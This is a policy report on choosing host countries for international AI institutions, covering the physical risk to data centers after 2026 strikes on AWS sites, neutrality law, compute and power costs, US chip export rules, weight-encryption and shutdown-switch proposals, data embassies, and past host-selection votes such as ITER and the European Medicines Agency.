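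AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions, and AWS advised customers to move their work out of the region.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an American military contractor, said the more sensitive government work was in US-only facilities, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data. Iran's explanation for the Bahrain strike does not account for the two buildings that the drones hit directly, which were in the UAE.

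AWS reported a further disruption in Bahrain on March 24 and attributed it to drone activity, according to BTW Media. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an Iranian strike damaged the company's operations in Bahrain again at the start of April, a day after the Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies. By April 30 the whole AWS Bahrain region was unavailable. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* describes what seems to be a still later strike, which the company's public dashboard did not confirm.

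AWS at first expected repairs to take months. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not restore the data and equipment in one of the UAE zones. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline, with damage in several zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers who had kept the only copies of their data in the affected places lost it permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The UAE has since considered putting data centers underground (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

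For a verification body, permanent data loss is more worrying than an outage. A single attack could destroy years of inspection records unless the body kept copies in another country, far enough away that one war would not reach both. Backups are harder to recommend for model weights, because RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves obtain them. A laboratory that only borrows weights should probably keep no backup and ask the developer for a new copy if it loses them. A joint project that owns its weights could not do this, so it would need a second site as well guarded as the first.

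### The general argument about overseas data centers

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with the March strikes and asks which AI facilities the US should allow abroad, and on what conditions. The question became pressing after President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Brookings names four risks: theft or sabotage, the host's legal powers over the site, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. Intelligence services have targeted overseas telecommunications for decades, but Brookings considers it new that a single building can hold so much of value and that its loss could so quickly become a strategic disadvantage.

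Data centers are hard to hide and easy to disable. An attacker can stop a whole cluster by wrecking its transformers, generators or cooling, without destroying the chips. Thick walls, underground halls, jamming and air defenses help, but they are expensive and may not withstand repeated swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Brookings also observes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. A host can promise inviolability because it controls its own police, but it cannot promise to shoot down every missile.

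The paper sets out a research program and does not estimate how likely any of these events are. It also takes a US perspective, treating overseas sites as the risky option. For an international institution, every site is abroad for most of its members, and a data center in Virginia would give Chinese or Indian members the same worries about legal powers and dependence that Brookings has about the Gulf. The paper's argument about physical attack applies more directly to such an institution. The US is safer from attack because it is far from its enemies and well defended, though a major war could still reach it.

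Brookings recommends sorting facilities by the work they do. Under that approach, a secretariat could operate from a tense region, since its staff can leave and its files are easy to copy. A damaged laboratory that had to move would lose months of testing. Losing a frontier training center could end a joint project, because replacing the chips alone might take longer than the project's members would wait.

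### Whether neutrality protects a site

Neutral countries are appealing hosts for equipment that rival powers might otherwise attack. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, neutral territory is inviolable, and a neutral state must not let a country at war set up a station there to communicate with its forces. However, it does not have to stop countries at war from using its ordinary telegraph and telephone lines, as long as it treats both sides alike.

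Nobody has settled whether a data center is more like a telegraph line or the forbidden station. One that only relays messages is closer to the telegraph line, while one that runs a model to choose targets for an army is closer to the station. In the second case, the army's enemy would demand that the host shut the data center down. If the host refused, some lawyers would say that the enemy state could take action against it directly.

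Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians. These rules come from a 1977 protocol that neither Iran nor the US has ratified, but most states accept them as binding custom. A building that serves both banks and an army can therefore become a lawful target, although the harm to the banks' customers might make a particular strike unlawful. If AWS was running military work in Bahrain, Iran had part of a legal case for striking that site, but it would still have had to show that the work mattered to the fighting and that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

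The Gulf strikes are a poor test of whether neutrality protects a country, because Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and American forces use an air base in the UAE. Both countries are also within easy range of Iranian drones, whereas a drone bound for Switzerland would have to cross the airspace of NATO members or Austria. Switzerland's location may protect a data center there at least as well as its legal neutrality does.

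Neutrality did not protect Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands from German invasion in 1940. Peaceful use and international inspection do not guarantee safety either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA safeguards, because the Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make a nuclear bomb. A government that thought a joint AI project was about to give its rivals a decisive advantage could likewise decide to attack it, even if the project had never done any military work.

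Neutrality therefore offers real but conditional protection, and both the host and the institution have to meet the condition. The institution would have to ban military work in its statute and let members check compliance. Renting space in a commercial data center would undermine this, because the institution could not know what other tenants were running, and an enemy could strike without proof of military use. A testing laboratory in its own building could credibly promise to do no military work, but this would be much harder for a joint development project if its members could give the finished model to their armies.

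Membership in the institution may deter an attack better than the host's neutrality. If the US and China both had staff and equipment at a site, neither could bomb it without harming its own people and property, and a third country that bombed it would anger both. This protection would weaken if either withdrew its staff, so the other members should treat a sudden withdrawal as a warning.

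## Computers, electricity, chips and staff, and whether to divide them between countries

The work an AI institution can do in a host country also depends on the chips, electricity and staff it can get there.

The most detailed public costing of a joint development project is *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a plan for a European laboratory written for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. The think tank's later blueprint proposed making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking. The laboratory would have bought 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, which would have drawn 470 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling. The plan is two years old, but its unit costs still show roughly how the functions compare. The testing laboratory in this table is hypothetical, scaled down from that plan.

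| Function | Computing | Electricity, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| **Secretariat or scientific panel** | Office computers and ordinary cloud services | That of an office building |
| **Testing through a developer's online interface** | The developer's own machines | That of an office building |
| **Testing on the institution's own chips** | 1,000 superchips, about €120 million with networks and buildings | About 3 MW |
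| **Joint development, as planned in 2024** | 200,000 superchips, about €24.5 billion with networks and buildings | Up to about 590 MW |
| **A frontier training run in 2030, as Belfield forecast** | Tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 | 5,000 MW |

The testing laboratory would have about as much computing power as the cluster that trained GPT-4, which Juijn and colleagues estimate was equivalent to 2,000 to 5,000 of the newer chips. It could run several frontier models at once, or retrain a small one to find out how its safeguards fail. Almost any developed country could supply the 3 MW it would need. Renting the chips might be cheaper than buying them, because testing comes in bursts before each release, but the cloud company's government could then interrupt the tests.

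### The cost of "CERN for AI"

The plan's budget was €31.5 billion over three years. This included €13 billion for chips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, and €5 billion for the networks connecting the chips. Another €4.5 billion was for a staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 a year each. The remaining €2.5 billion was for energy and other operating costs.

Juijn and colleagues chose this size to compete with the leading companies by 2026, but it would not have been enough. In "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating site, Colossus 2, had 946 MW of computing equipment, twice the plan's total. The plan allowed for up to five campuses, and if it had been split equally among five, each would have had a tenth of the power of Colossus 2.

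Any government that proposes a joint project now should expect the same problem. The largest sites will keep growing while the project's members negotiate, so a host needs room and power for expansion as well as for the first building.

### The price of electricity and its availability

The plan's energy figure does not follow from its own assumptions. Juijn and colleagues assumed that cooling and other overheads would add 25% to the machines' consumption, that the machines would run at 80% of capacity, and that power would cost €0.07 per kilowatt-hour. Three years have 26,280 hours, so the sum is:

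470 MW × 1.25 × 0.80 × 26,280 hours = 12.35 million megawatt-hours

At €70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about €0.86 billion. The plan's chart shows €1.5 billion, which would imply a price of about €120 per megawatt-hour. The error is only about 2% of the total budget.

Even expensive electricity would not have changed the total much. At €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the bill would have risen to about €1.85 billion. A host that charged less than half as much as its rival would have saved the project about €1 billion, or 3% of its cost.

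The site would need a grid connection for up to 590 MW, since the machines sometimes run at full capacity, and this is harder to get than cheap electricity. *AI data centres in Europe*, also by the think tank CFG, reports that permits for a large data center take more than 24 months in most EU countries and often more than 48. A four-year wait would have outlasted the plan's budget period. If the project had already hired its staff, each year of delay would have cost €1.5 billion in salaries alone. Connecting the site one year earlier could therefore save more money than three years of cheap electricity.

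CFG proposes special zones where authorities would have to decide on permits within 180 days. Each zone would start with 200 MW and grow to between 500 and 1,000 MW by 2030, depending on the country. Old coal plants are promising sites because they already have grid connections and industrial zoning. A government bidding for a joint project could prepare such a site before the vote. The other members should give more weight to a signed grid connection agreement than to a promised discount.

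Water and land also limit the choice. The largest AI sites may use 19 million liters of water a day, about as much as a city of 50,000 people, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). A training site may need at least 200 acres, which rules out the diplomatic quarter of most cities.

### Where the staff would work

Juijn and colleagues set separate location criteria for staff and computers. Researchers need a large city with good transport, an existing AI community and amenities that attract people from abroad. Data centers need space, steady low-carbon power such as hydroelectric or nuclear, fast internet connections and good freight links. They therefore proposed one site for staff and one to five for computers. They compared this to the United States, where much of the talent lives in California and companies have built many data centers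 in Arizona.

The main argument for putting all staff at one site is that top AI talent is scarce. Juijn and colleagues cite a study that found 55% of it in the US and the UK, and they argue that researchers learn faster when they work near each other. They concede that several smaller centers would bring more diverse opinions and be open to more people. An international institution has a further reason to consider several centers, because a member country gains little from a laboratory if its citizens cannot get visas for the host city.

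In the plan, staff cost five times as much as electricity at €0.07 per kWh. If the project could recruit the same people for 20% less in a popular city, it would save about as much as its entire electricity bill. The plan assumes a cost per person well above UN pay scales, so an institution bound by those scales would struggle to hire anywhere.

Security limits how far staff can be from the computers they use. Juijn and colleagues planned for the most sensitive work to be done at RAND's third and fourth security levels, where researchers in one city could use machines in another through tightly controlled connections. The draft standard for the fifth level cuts the most sensitive network off from the outside world, so people working directly on the models there would have to travel to the machines. That would make a remote site, such as a valley with a hydroelectric dam, much less attractive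 for the computers.

### The American chip rules

Export controls are a state's rules on which goods and technology may go abroad and to whom. Because Nvidia and its main competitors are American, US controls can keep advanced AI chips from a host country even if it has plenty of money and electricity.

The current rules took effect on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office. The rule covers both where the chips go and who uses them.

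Exporters already needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. They now also need one for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. An AI institution in Singapore would therefore need American permission to buy its own chips, but it could rent them from an American cloud company operating there. That would leave it more dependent on the US than an institution in Switzerland, which is not on the list.

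The second test is based on the data center's customers. A supplier needs a license to send chips to any data center outside the US if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to an entity based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100 chips would reach that threshold, based on Nvidia's specifications.

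An organization headquartered in Shanghai would appear to fall under this test even if it rented computers in Geneva. An institution based in Geneva could use its own chips freely, but it would need a license before giving a Chinese university or company access above the threshold. Dividing the machines between countries would not help because, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the capacity of data centers that work as one system. The rule also covers later changes of use, so if China joined the institution five years after the chips arrived and its researchers then wanted access, the operator would have to apply to Washington.

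The Bureau of Industry and Security can also punish a host that tolerates evasion. The US may restrict imports from the country, require new licenses for chips or downgrade its status in the export control system. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Export officials may not make the final decision on an exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

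A rich host can negotiate easier access to chips, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has done. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE to a more favorable group of countries, which lets the UAE's government and approved companies import AI chips without individual licenses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42, Core42 and MGX, and American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). In explaining the change, the Commerce Department cited the UAE's long military partnership with the US and its commitment to keep American technology from being diverted.

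Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that only approved entities can get access to AI chips. A company in the UAE that is not on the list has to ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security to add it, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). An international institution in Abu Dhabi would presumably have to do the same or rent from an approved company. The US would therefore still decide who could install chips in a data center that the UAE paid for.

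These rules change faster than anyone can build a large data center. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce that system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the treatment of certain chips in January 2026, before the UAE's upgrade in July and the new restrictions in November. A project that chose Malaysia in 2025 for its cheap land and power would have seen the chip rules change before it finished building.

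The members should therefore settle chip supply in the founding treaty before they choose a host. The US could promise licenses for the life of the project, including for replacement chips, and the institution could let American officials verify where its chips are. CFG suggests a similar bargain for the EU, which would get easier access to chips that report their approximate location. Chinese members would probably object to an American tracking system, so the institution might have to check the locations itself and share the results with everyone.

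### "Intelsat for AGI"

A project could divide its machines among several host countries instead of choosing one. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a detailed version of this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

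MacAskill suggests nine founding members for a joint AI project. Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would contract development to one or more companies. The US would hold 52% of the shares and could decide most votes alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and agreement from two-thirds of the founders.

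Half the project's compute would be in the US and half in other founding countries. MacAskill reasons that putting data centers in the US makes the project more attractive to Washington and therefore more feasible. Electricity is also generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries, and the supply would be easier to expand than in many countries. Two safeguards would limit what the US could do with its half. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. The project would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

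Six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the weights, so any four can block it. The UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could therefore act together to block the US, and so could the four chip countries. Six founders could also unlock the weights without US agreement, and the US would probably want to change that.

MacAskill mentions Shamir's secret sharing as a way to do this. A practical system would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key and split only the key, because each share is as large as the secret. To split a key *s* so that six of nine founders can recover it, a computer picks five random numbers and forms the curve

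*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore *s*, its value at *x* = 0. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders who conspired would learn nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

MacAskill presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

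The original Intelsat did not have to choose a host country for its satellites because they were in orbit, outside any country's territory, and members could own the ground stations on their own soil. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, but the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). An AI project could also rewrite its voting rules, but it could not easily move half of its data centers out of the US.

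### If a host seizes the site

A host might seize a site because it feared that the project would benefit a rival, or because it considered the latest model too valuable to share. A headquarters agreement would make the seizure illegal but would not physically prevent it. The host's gain would depend on what the computers were doing when its soldiers or police arrived.

The encryption works best if the data centers are idle when a government seizes them. Suppose the US took over the American data centers while every copy of the model's weights was locked. It would have the chips but only one share of the key. The other eight founders would each have a share, so if they kept an encrypted copy abroad, they could unlock it and keep running the model on their half of the machines. That would be a strong deterrent, because the government that broke the agreement would lose the model while its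 partners kept it.

The protection is much weaker while a model is running, because the chips normally hold the weights in decrypted form. Two terabytes of weights could be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in less than three minutes. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which would slow down a host that tried to copy the weights but controlled only the building. But the US also has legal power over Nvidia, which designs the chips and the software that controls them, and could order it to help.

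A frontier project would rarely have all its machines idle. Training runs last for months and save copies of the model along the way, and a finished model that serves customers runs in many places at once. The two-thirds rule governs when the founders first unlock a model, but they cannot lock it again once somebody has copied it.

The shutdown switches are meant to stop a host that seizes the data center, but the host can cut the cables before a signal arrives from London or Tokyo. Bostrom's idea of requiring regular approval from several countries works better, because a data center cut off from the outside would stop by itself. The host would then have only until the next approval was due to copy the weights. A day between approvals would be far too long, but if the interval were only a few minutes, a damaged undersea cable would be enough to stop a training run.

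MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept the switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, where each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. This protects the other founders only if some of their chips are in the US and the host cannot interfere with the destruction mechanism. If they can destroy only the chips on their own territory, the half in the US would still work.

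Encryption and other locks cannot secure what the developers know. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, all of which are American or American-owned. If the US withdrew, it could order or pay them to train a similar model on the seized chips. Encryption might then delay the US by months, giving the other founders time to negotiate or continue without it, though they would still need American chips to keep up.

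A host can also withhold a project's output without seizing anything. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. After Iran's revolution the two countries disputed the contract, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Members of an AI project could reduce this risk by receiving an encrypted copy of each model, and the software needed to run it, as soon as training ends.

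### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that a country keeps abroad, protected by treaty from the local authorities. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set one up there, to keep copies of essential government records in case an attack or invasion made the originals unusable. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. The arrangement gives a rented part of a data center roughly the same protection as a diplomatic mission.

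Other countries offer something similar through their own laws. Bahrain allows foreign law to govern data in designated cloud facilities, with approval in each case. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with three kinds of data hub, from sites that operate only under the guest country's law to shared ones where foreign law covers particular customers' work. The World Economic Forum notes that a government can set up such a scheme faster than it can negotiate a treaty. But the host's parliament can repeal the law, so an institution would be safer with a treaty.

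The Forum's 2026 framework lists five subjects for governments to agree on: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Several of its recommendations would suit an AI institution. Operators should be able to move data and software to another site without depending on one supplier, and they should rehearse such moves. An independent body should review a log of every request for access. The agreement might also stop the host from taking back capacity when its own demand rises, a realistic risk where data centers compete with households for electricity.

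The framework is written for states. Estonia can apply Estonian law to its servers in Luxembourg, but an international institution has no criminal code or data protection law of its own. Its treaty would have to specify which rules apply and who can investigate a theft inside the server room.

Data embassies are best for storage. A verification body could keep encrypted copies of its inspection records in one, far from its headquarters, and the founders of a joint project could do the same with model weights. The records of a few hundred inspections would fit in a single cabinet. The host would gain little by seizing files it could not read.

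Running a large model in a data embassy is harder than storing data there. The machines have to decrypt the model's weights, the host has to supply steady power, and American export rules apply to the chips regardless of which country's law governs the facility. Bahrain's legal protection for foreign data also did not keep Amazon's cloud region there working after the Iranian strikes of 2026.

### How many sites

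During training, thousands of chips each work on a share of the data and then combine their results before the next step. Long distances slow this exchange. If each step sent two terabytes over a one-terabit-per-second link, the transfer would take 16 seconds, and much of the equipment might sit idle during that time. Combining results less often reduces the delay but can make training less effective. Juijn and colleagues concluded that spreading the chips over all participating countries would waste too much money because the chips have to exchange data so quickly, and they set the limit at five campuses.

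Spreading chips across many countries also keeps each site small. Juijn and colleagues note that because the EU had spread its investment in public supercomputers over many countries, no single machine could have more than about 5,000 of the new superchips. The plan's 200,000 superchips would have filled up to five campuses with at least 40,000 each, enough for each campus to train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing.

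A project can avoid much of the slowdown by giving each campus its own task. Juijn and colleagues wanted three to ten research programs exploring different routes to trustworthy AI, and these could run at separate sites without constant communication. One campus could also train models while another tested them. But no single model could then use all the chips, which would hurt a project trying to stay ahead of the largest companies.

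A second site with a full copy of the weights protects against losing them to war or fire, but it gives thieves another target. The next table shows the 2024 plan divided into equal campuses in different countries. For illustration, it assumes that each campus holds the full weights and has an independent 5% chance of theft each year, though nobody knows the real figure.

| Campuses | Share of compute one host could seize | Power connection for each | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
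|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 590 MW | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 290 MW | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 200 MW | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 120 MW | 23% |

Most of the protection against a host government comes from the second and third campuses. Adding a second campus halves the share that a single government can take, while expanding from three to five lowers that share only from 33% to 20% and adds nine percentage points to the risk of theft. Three campuses would also each nearly fit into a 200 MW zone, and more countries could soon supply a zone of that size than a single 590 MW connection.

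Each campus also adds another government that the project must satisfy. The project would have to negotiate another agreement on immunity, obtain permits and a grid connection, and persuade the US to keep allowing chips into that country. It would also need more guards and more vetted engineers, who are already scarce. Governments that pay for the project will still want their own campus, and Juijn and colleagues expected the idea to be tempting.

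For a joint development project, two or three campuses therefore look better than one or five, provided that each can train a useful model alone and that no host has much more than half the compute. MacAskill's proposal only nominally meets the second condition, because the US would also have the contractors and its own companies' data centers. A testing laboratory is small enough to stay in one building, with its records copied to a data embassy. If the members distrust its host, they could pay for a second laboratory in another country to repeat the most important tests. Equipping it would cost about €120 million at the 2024 prices.

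## How states choose a host: bids, votes and bargains

When several countries want to host an institution, its members usually collect offers and then vote or bargain. A city can lead the first round of voting and still lose, and a government that gives up the site can still receive contracts, senior posts or a second facility.

### What hosts offer and what they gain

Land and funding helped New York become the seat of the United Nations. Johnson (2015), in *Location, Location, Location*, a draft paper on how organizations get their headquarters, recounts that the Rockefeller family gave $8.5 million to buy the site in Manhattan. The city added land and building work worth more than $15 million, and Congress lent $65 million for 32 years without interest.

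Recent offers include more kinds of support. *Walking the extra mile* (Groen 2022) reports that in 2012 Switzerland promised the Green Climate Fund rent-free offices in Geneva, 3 million francs a year for three years toward running costs, and another million a year to help developing countries work with the fund. Staff would get tax privileges and immunities, and their spouses could work in Switzerland. Some hosts also pay for staff. Austria, for example, funded a junior professional for two years at an energy organization in Vienna.

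Hosts expect a return on this money. In the 1940s the State Department privately told Congress that the UN would bring in about $20 million a year in jobs and purchases, and would strengthen American leadership within the organization. The Swiss government said in 2014 that hosting gave the country a political weight far greater than its size. Competition also raises the amount hosts spend. After losing the competition to host the Green Climate Fund, Switzerland increased its hosting budget from 72 million francs to 117 million for 2016–2019.

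The influence a host gains is harder to measure than the jobs. In 1945 C. Wilfred Jenks, an official of the International Labour Organization, advised against putting organizations in great powers and, less strongly, in national capitals, because the host would be tempted to interfere. States have often ignored this advice. Johnson counted 55 global intergovernmental organizations in 2000, 49 of them in nine countries of Western Europe and North America. France, the UK and the US together had about half. This pattern is consistent with powerful states using hosting to gain informal influence, but good airports and the pull of existing organizations could also explain it, and Johnson had not yet controlled for these.

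An institution can use rival bids to get more from a host it already has. Sustainable Energy for All, which began as a UN initiative, rented 405 square meters in Vienna at Austria's expense. It then took more space on the same floor, told the government it would leave unless Austria paid for that too, and in 2015 invited other countries to bid. Groen reports that Austria paid for 736 square meters and changed its law to give hybrid organizations like this one tax benefits and limited immunities. An AI secretariat in rented offices could bargain in the same way, but a joint project with a gigawatt data center could not credibly threaten to move. It would have to negotiate its terms before construction began.

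### Groen's study of four host cities

Groen's dissertation examines why some bids succeed by comparing one successful and one failed bid in each of four cities (Geneva, The Hague, Vienna and Copenhagen) between 1995 and 2015. According to its summary, the evidence comes from 175 interviews with 150 people and more than 200 documents, including bids, policy papers and letters between governments and institutions.

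Groen found no link between a bid's success and how well the host's ministries and city agencies worked together, though research on public administration had suggested one. The Swiss officials and others who worked on the Green Climate Fund bid rated their cooperation 8.7 out of 10 and lost in the first round, while those who worked on the bid for the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat rated theirs 9 and won. Bids that closely followed the host's own policies and branding tended to fail, while bidders whose priorities resembled those of international staff tended to succeed. Involving many kinds of supporters, such as charities, academics and businesses, also helped.

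International staff and governments often have different priorities. Groen found that staff cared most about a favorable headquarters agreement, international schools, a pleasant city and jobs for their partners. Governments more often stressed political stability, hospitals and the presence of related organizations. One agency can also defeat a bid that the rest of the government supports. Copenhagen lost Sustainable Energy for All after the Danish tax ministry blocked the exemptions it wanted.

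Eight cases from four rich European cities cannot establish general rules, and Groen presents the work as exploratory. People may also remember a bid more favourably because they know it won. The finding about policy alignment is weak for Geneva, where the two measures give opposite results. The successful bid touched on more of the host's policy goals than the failed one (83% against 67% of the possible matches), but fewer of the matches went into detail (58% against 67%). Studying what the institution needs is still sensible advice, but it may not be enough, because several interviewees thought that alliances between voting states had decided the outcome.

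### The Arms Trade Treaty vote, 2015

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its members met in Cancún in August 2015 to choose a seat for a secretariat that would start with about three employees. Geneva, Vienna and Port of Spain, the capital of Trinidad and Tobago, were candidates.

The three candidates agreed on the rules, which the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat's *Informal Ballot Procedure* (2015) sets out. States would vote in secret. A city with two-thirds of the votes in the first round would win. Otherwise the last-placed city would withdraw, and a simple majority would decide between the other two. The Trinidad and Tobago Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of First Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2015) gives the count:

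| City | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| **Port of Spain** | 32 | 32 |
| **Geneva** | 21 | 35 |
| **Vienna** | 14 | withdrew |

Port of Spain received 32 of the 67 votes in the first round, 13 short of the 45 it needed to win immediately. If the secretariat had gone to the city with the most votes in a single round, Port of Spain would have won with 48%, unless Vienna's supporters had foreseen this and voted for Geneva from the start. Geneva won under the rules that the candidates chose, but two of its final supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides.

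Geneva gained exactly as many votes as Vienna lost. Groen concludes that all of Vienna's supporters moved to Geneva, which is the simplest explanation. But the ballot was secret, so a few of them may have moved to Port of Spain while the same number of Port of Spain's supporters moved to Geneva.

A runoff favours a city that many states would accept as a second choice, but only if that city has enough first-choice support to stay in the contest. The winner is therefore not necessarily the city that would beat each of the others in a direct vote. Vienna had already withdrawn, so it never faced Geneva alone, but if all 32 supporters of Port of Spain had preferred Vienna to Geneva, Vienna would have won that vote by 46 to 21.

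The offers were similar. In the Arms Trade Treaty's *Questionnaire for candidate cities* (2015), Austria promised up to five years' rent and as much as €100,000 for equipment. Switzerland promised free offices for four years, renewable, an unspecified sum for furniture and equipment, and free use of a conference center. Geneva's main advantage was that 68 of the treaty's 72 members already had permanent missions there. Swiss lobbyists stressed this to African governments, some of whose diplomats were unsure how they would travel to Trinidad. The Stimson Center's *First Arms Trade Treaty Conference of States Parties Concludes in Cancun* describes the choice as one between a secretariat in Europe, close to the UN, and an independent one in the Global South. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, saw clear logistical advantages in Geneva but considered the result a lost opportunity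 to put the secretariat in a country badly affected by illegal weapons.

Trinidad and Tobago withdrew after the second round, so the conference could approve Geneva by consensus. An AI institution would also benefit if the losing bidder withdrew, since it needs that state to join and pay its dues. But consensus came easily for an office with a handful of staff, whereas a government that lost a bid to host a frontier laboratory by three votes might prefer to build its own.

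### The ITER bargain, 2005

By December 2003, the partners in the ITER fusion reactor were deadlocked over whether to build it at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan, according to the European Commission (2006). China and Russia backed the French site, while the US and South Korea backed the Japanese one. The partners could not settle the dispute by majority vote because they needed everyone's money and technology. In 2004 the EU indicated that it might go ahead without some of its partners, SpaceWar reported.

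The ITER partners agreed on a site by offering concessions to the side that would not host. The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *Joint Paper* (2005) lists what "the Host" and "the non-Host" would each receive. The host would provide 40% of the staff and the non-host 20%, leaving 40% for the other four partners. The host would also support a qualified candidate from the non-host as director-general, hold a significant number of council meetings on the non-host's territory, and accept weighted voting that kept it from dominating the council.

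In June 2005 the ITER partners chose Cadarache, and Japan accepted the package meant for the non-host. Japan would get 20% of the industrial contracts, with the extra share taken from the EU's, according to Physics Today's *Deal puts ITER in Europe, compensates Japan*. The EU also promised to support a Japanese bid to host ITER's planned successor. According to the European Commission, each side would put 46 billion yen, or €339 million, into related research in Japan. That work included a computing center at Rokkasho, the site Japan had proposed for ITER.

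Only one country can host a reactor, but negotiators can keep offering the loser contracts, posts and research money until it accepts. The EU had already done this internally. Spain gave up its candidate site, Vandellòs, and Barcelona later got the agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER. The method works best with a few partners who have a lot to trade. It favours governments that can wait or build alone, and a small member that can do neither has little bargaining power.

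Some concessions made to settle the choice of host can harm the institution. ITER's partners nominated Kaname Ikeda of Japan as director-general in November 2005, according to CORDIS's *ITER partners agree on management team*, and another Japanese director followed in 2010. An outside review in 2013 strongly criticized ITER's management and urged a faster change of director. The reactor's delays also had other causes, including the division of manufacturing among the members, which was partly a way to share contracts. In a joint AI project, a second campus or a share of the construction work would be safer to trade than control of security or the right to stop a training run.

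In 2009, states divided the International Renewable Energy Agency among three candidate cities. Germany and Austria withdrew their bids when they saw how much support Abu Dhabi had, and Abu Dhabi got the headquarters. Bonn then received the agency's innovation center and Vienna a liaison office. An AI verification body could put its headquarters in one candidate country and a training school or backup archive in another, if it needed both.

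### Drawing lots for the European Medicines Agency, 2017

Britain's decision to leave the EU forced the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs, to leave London with about 900 staff. Nineteen cities offered to take it. The other 27 governments voted on November 20, 2017.

In the first round of the 2017 vote on relocating the European Medicines Agency, each government gave three points to its favorite city, two to its second choice and one to its third. A city that 14 governments ranked first would have won immediately, but none did. Milan led with 25 points, and Amsterdam and Copenhagen had 20 each. These three advanced to a second round, in which each government had one vote. Milan led again with 12 votes, ahead of Amsterdam with 9 and Copenhagen with 5. In the final, Milan and Amsterdam received 13 votes each. One government abstained, which made the tie possible. It was reportedly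 Slovakia, whose capital had lost in the first round. Estonia, which was chairing the meeting, drew lots, and Amsterdam won. Paris also beat Dublin by lot that evening to host the European Banking Authority.

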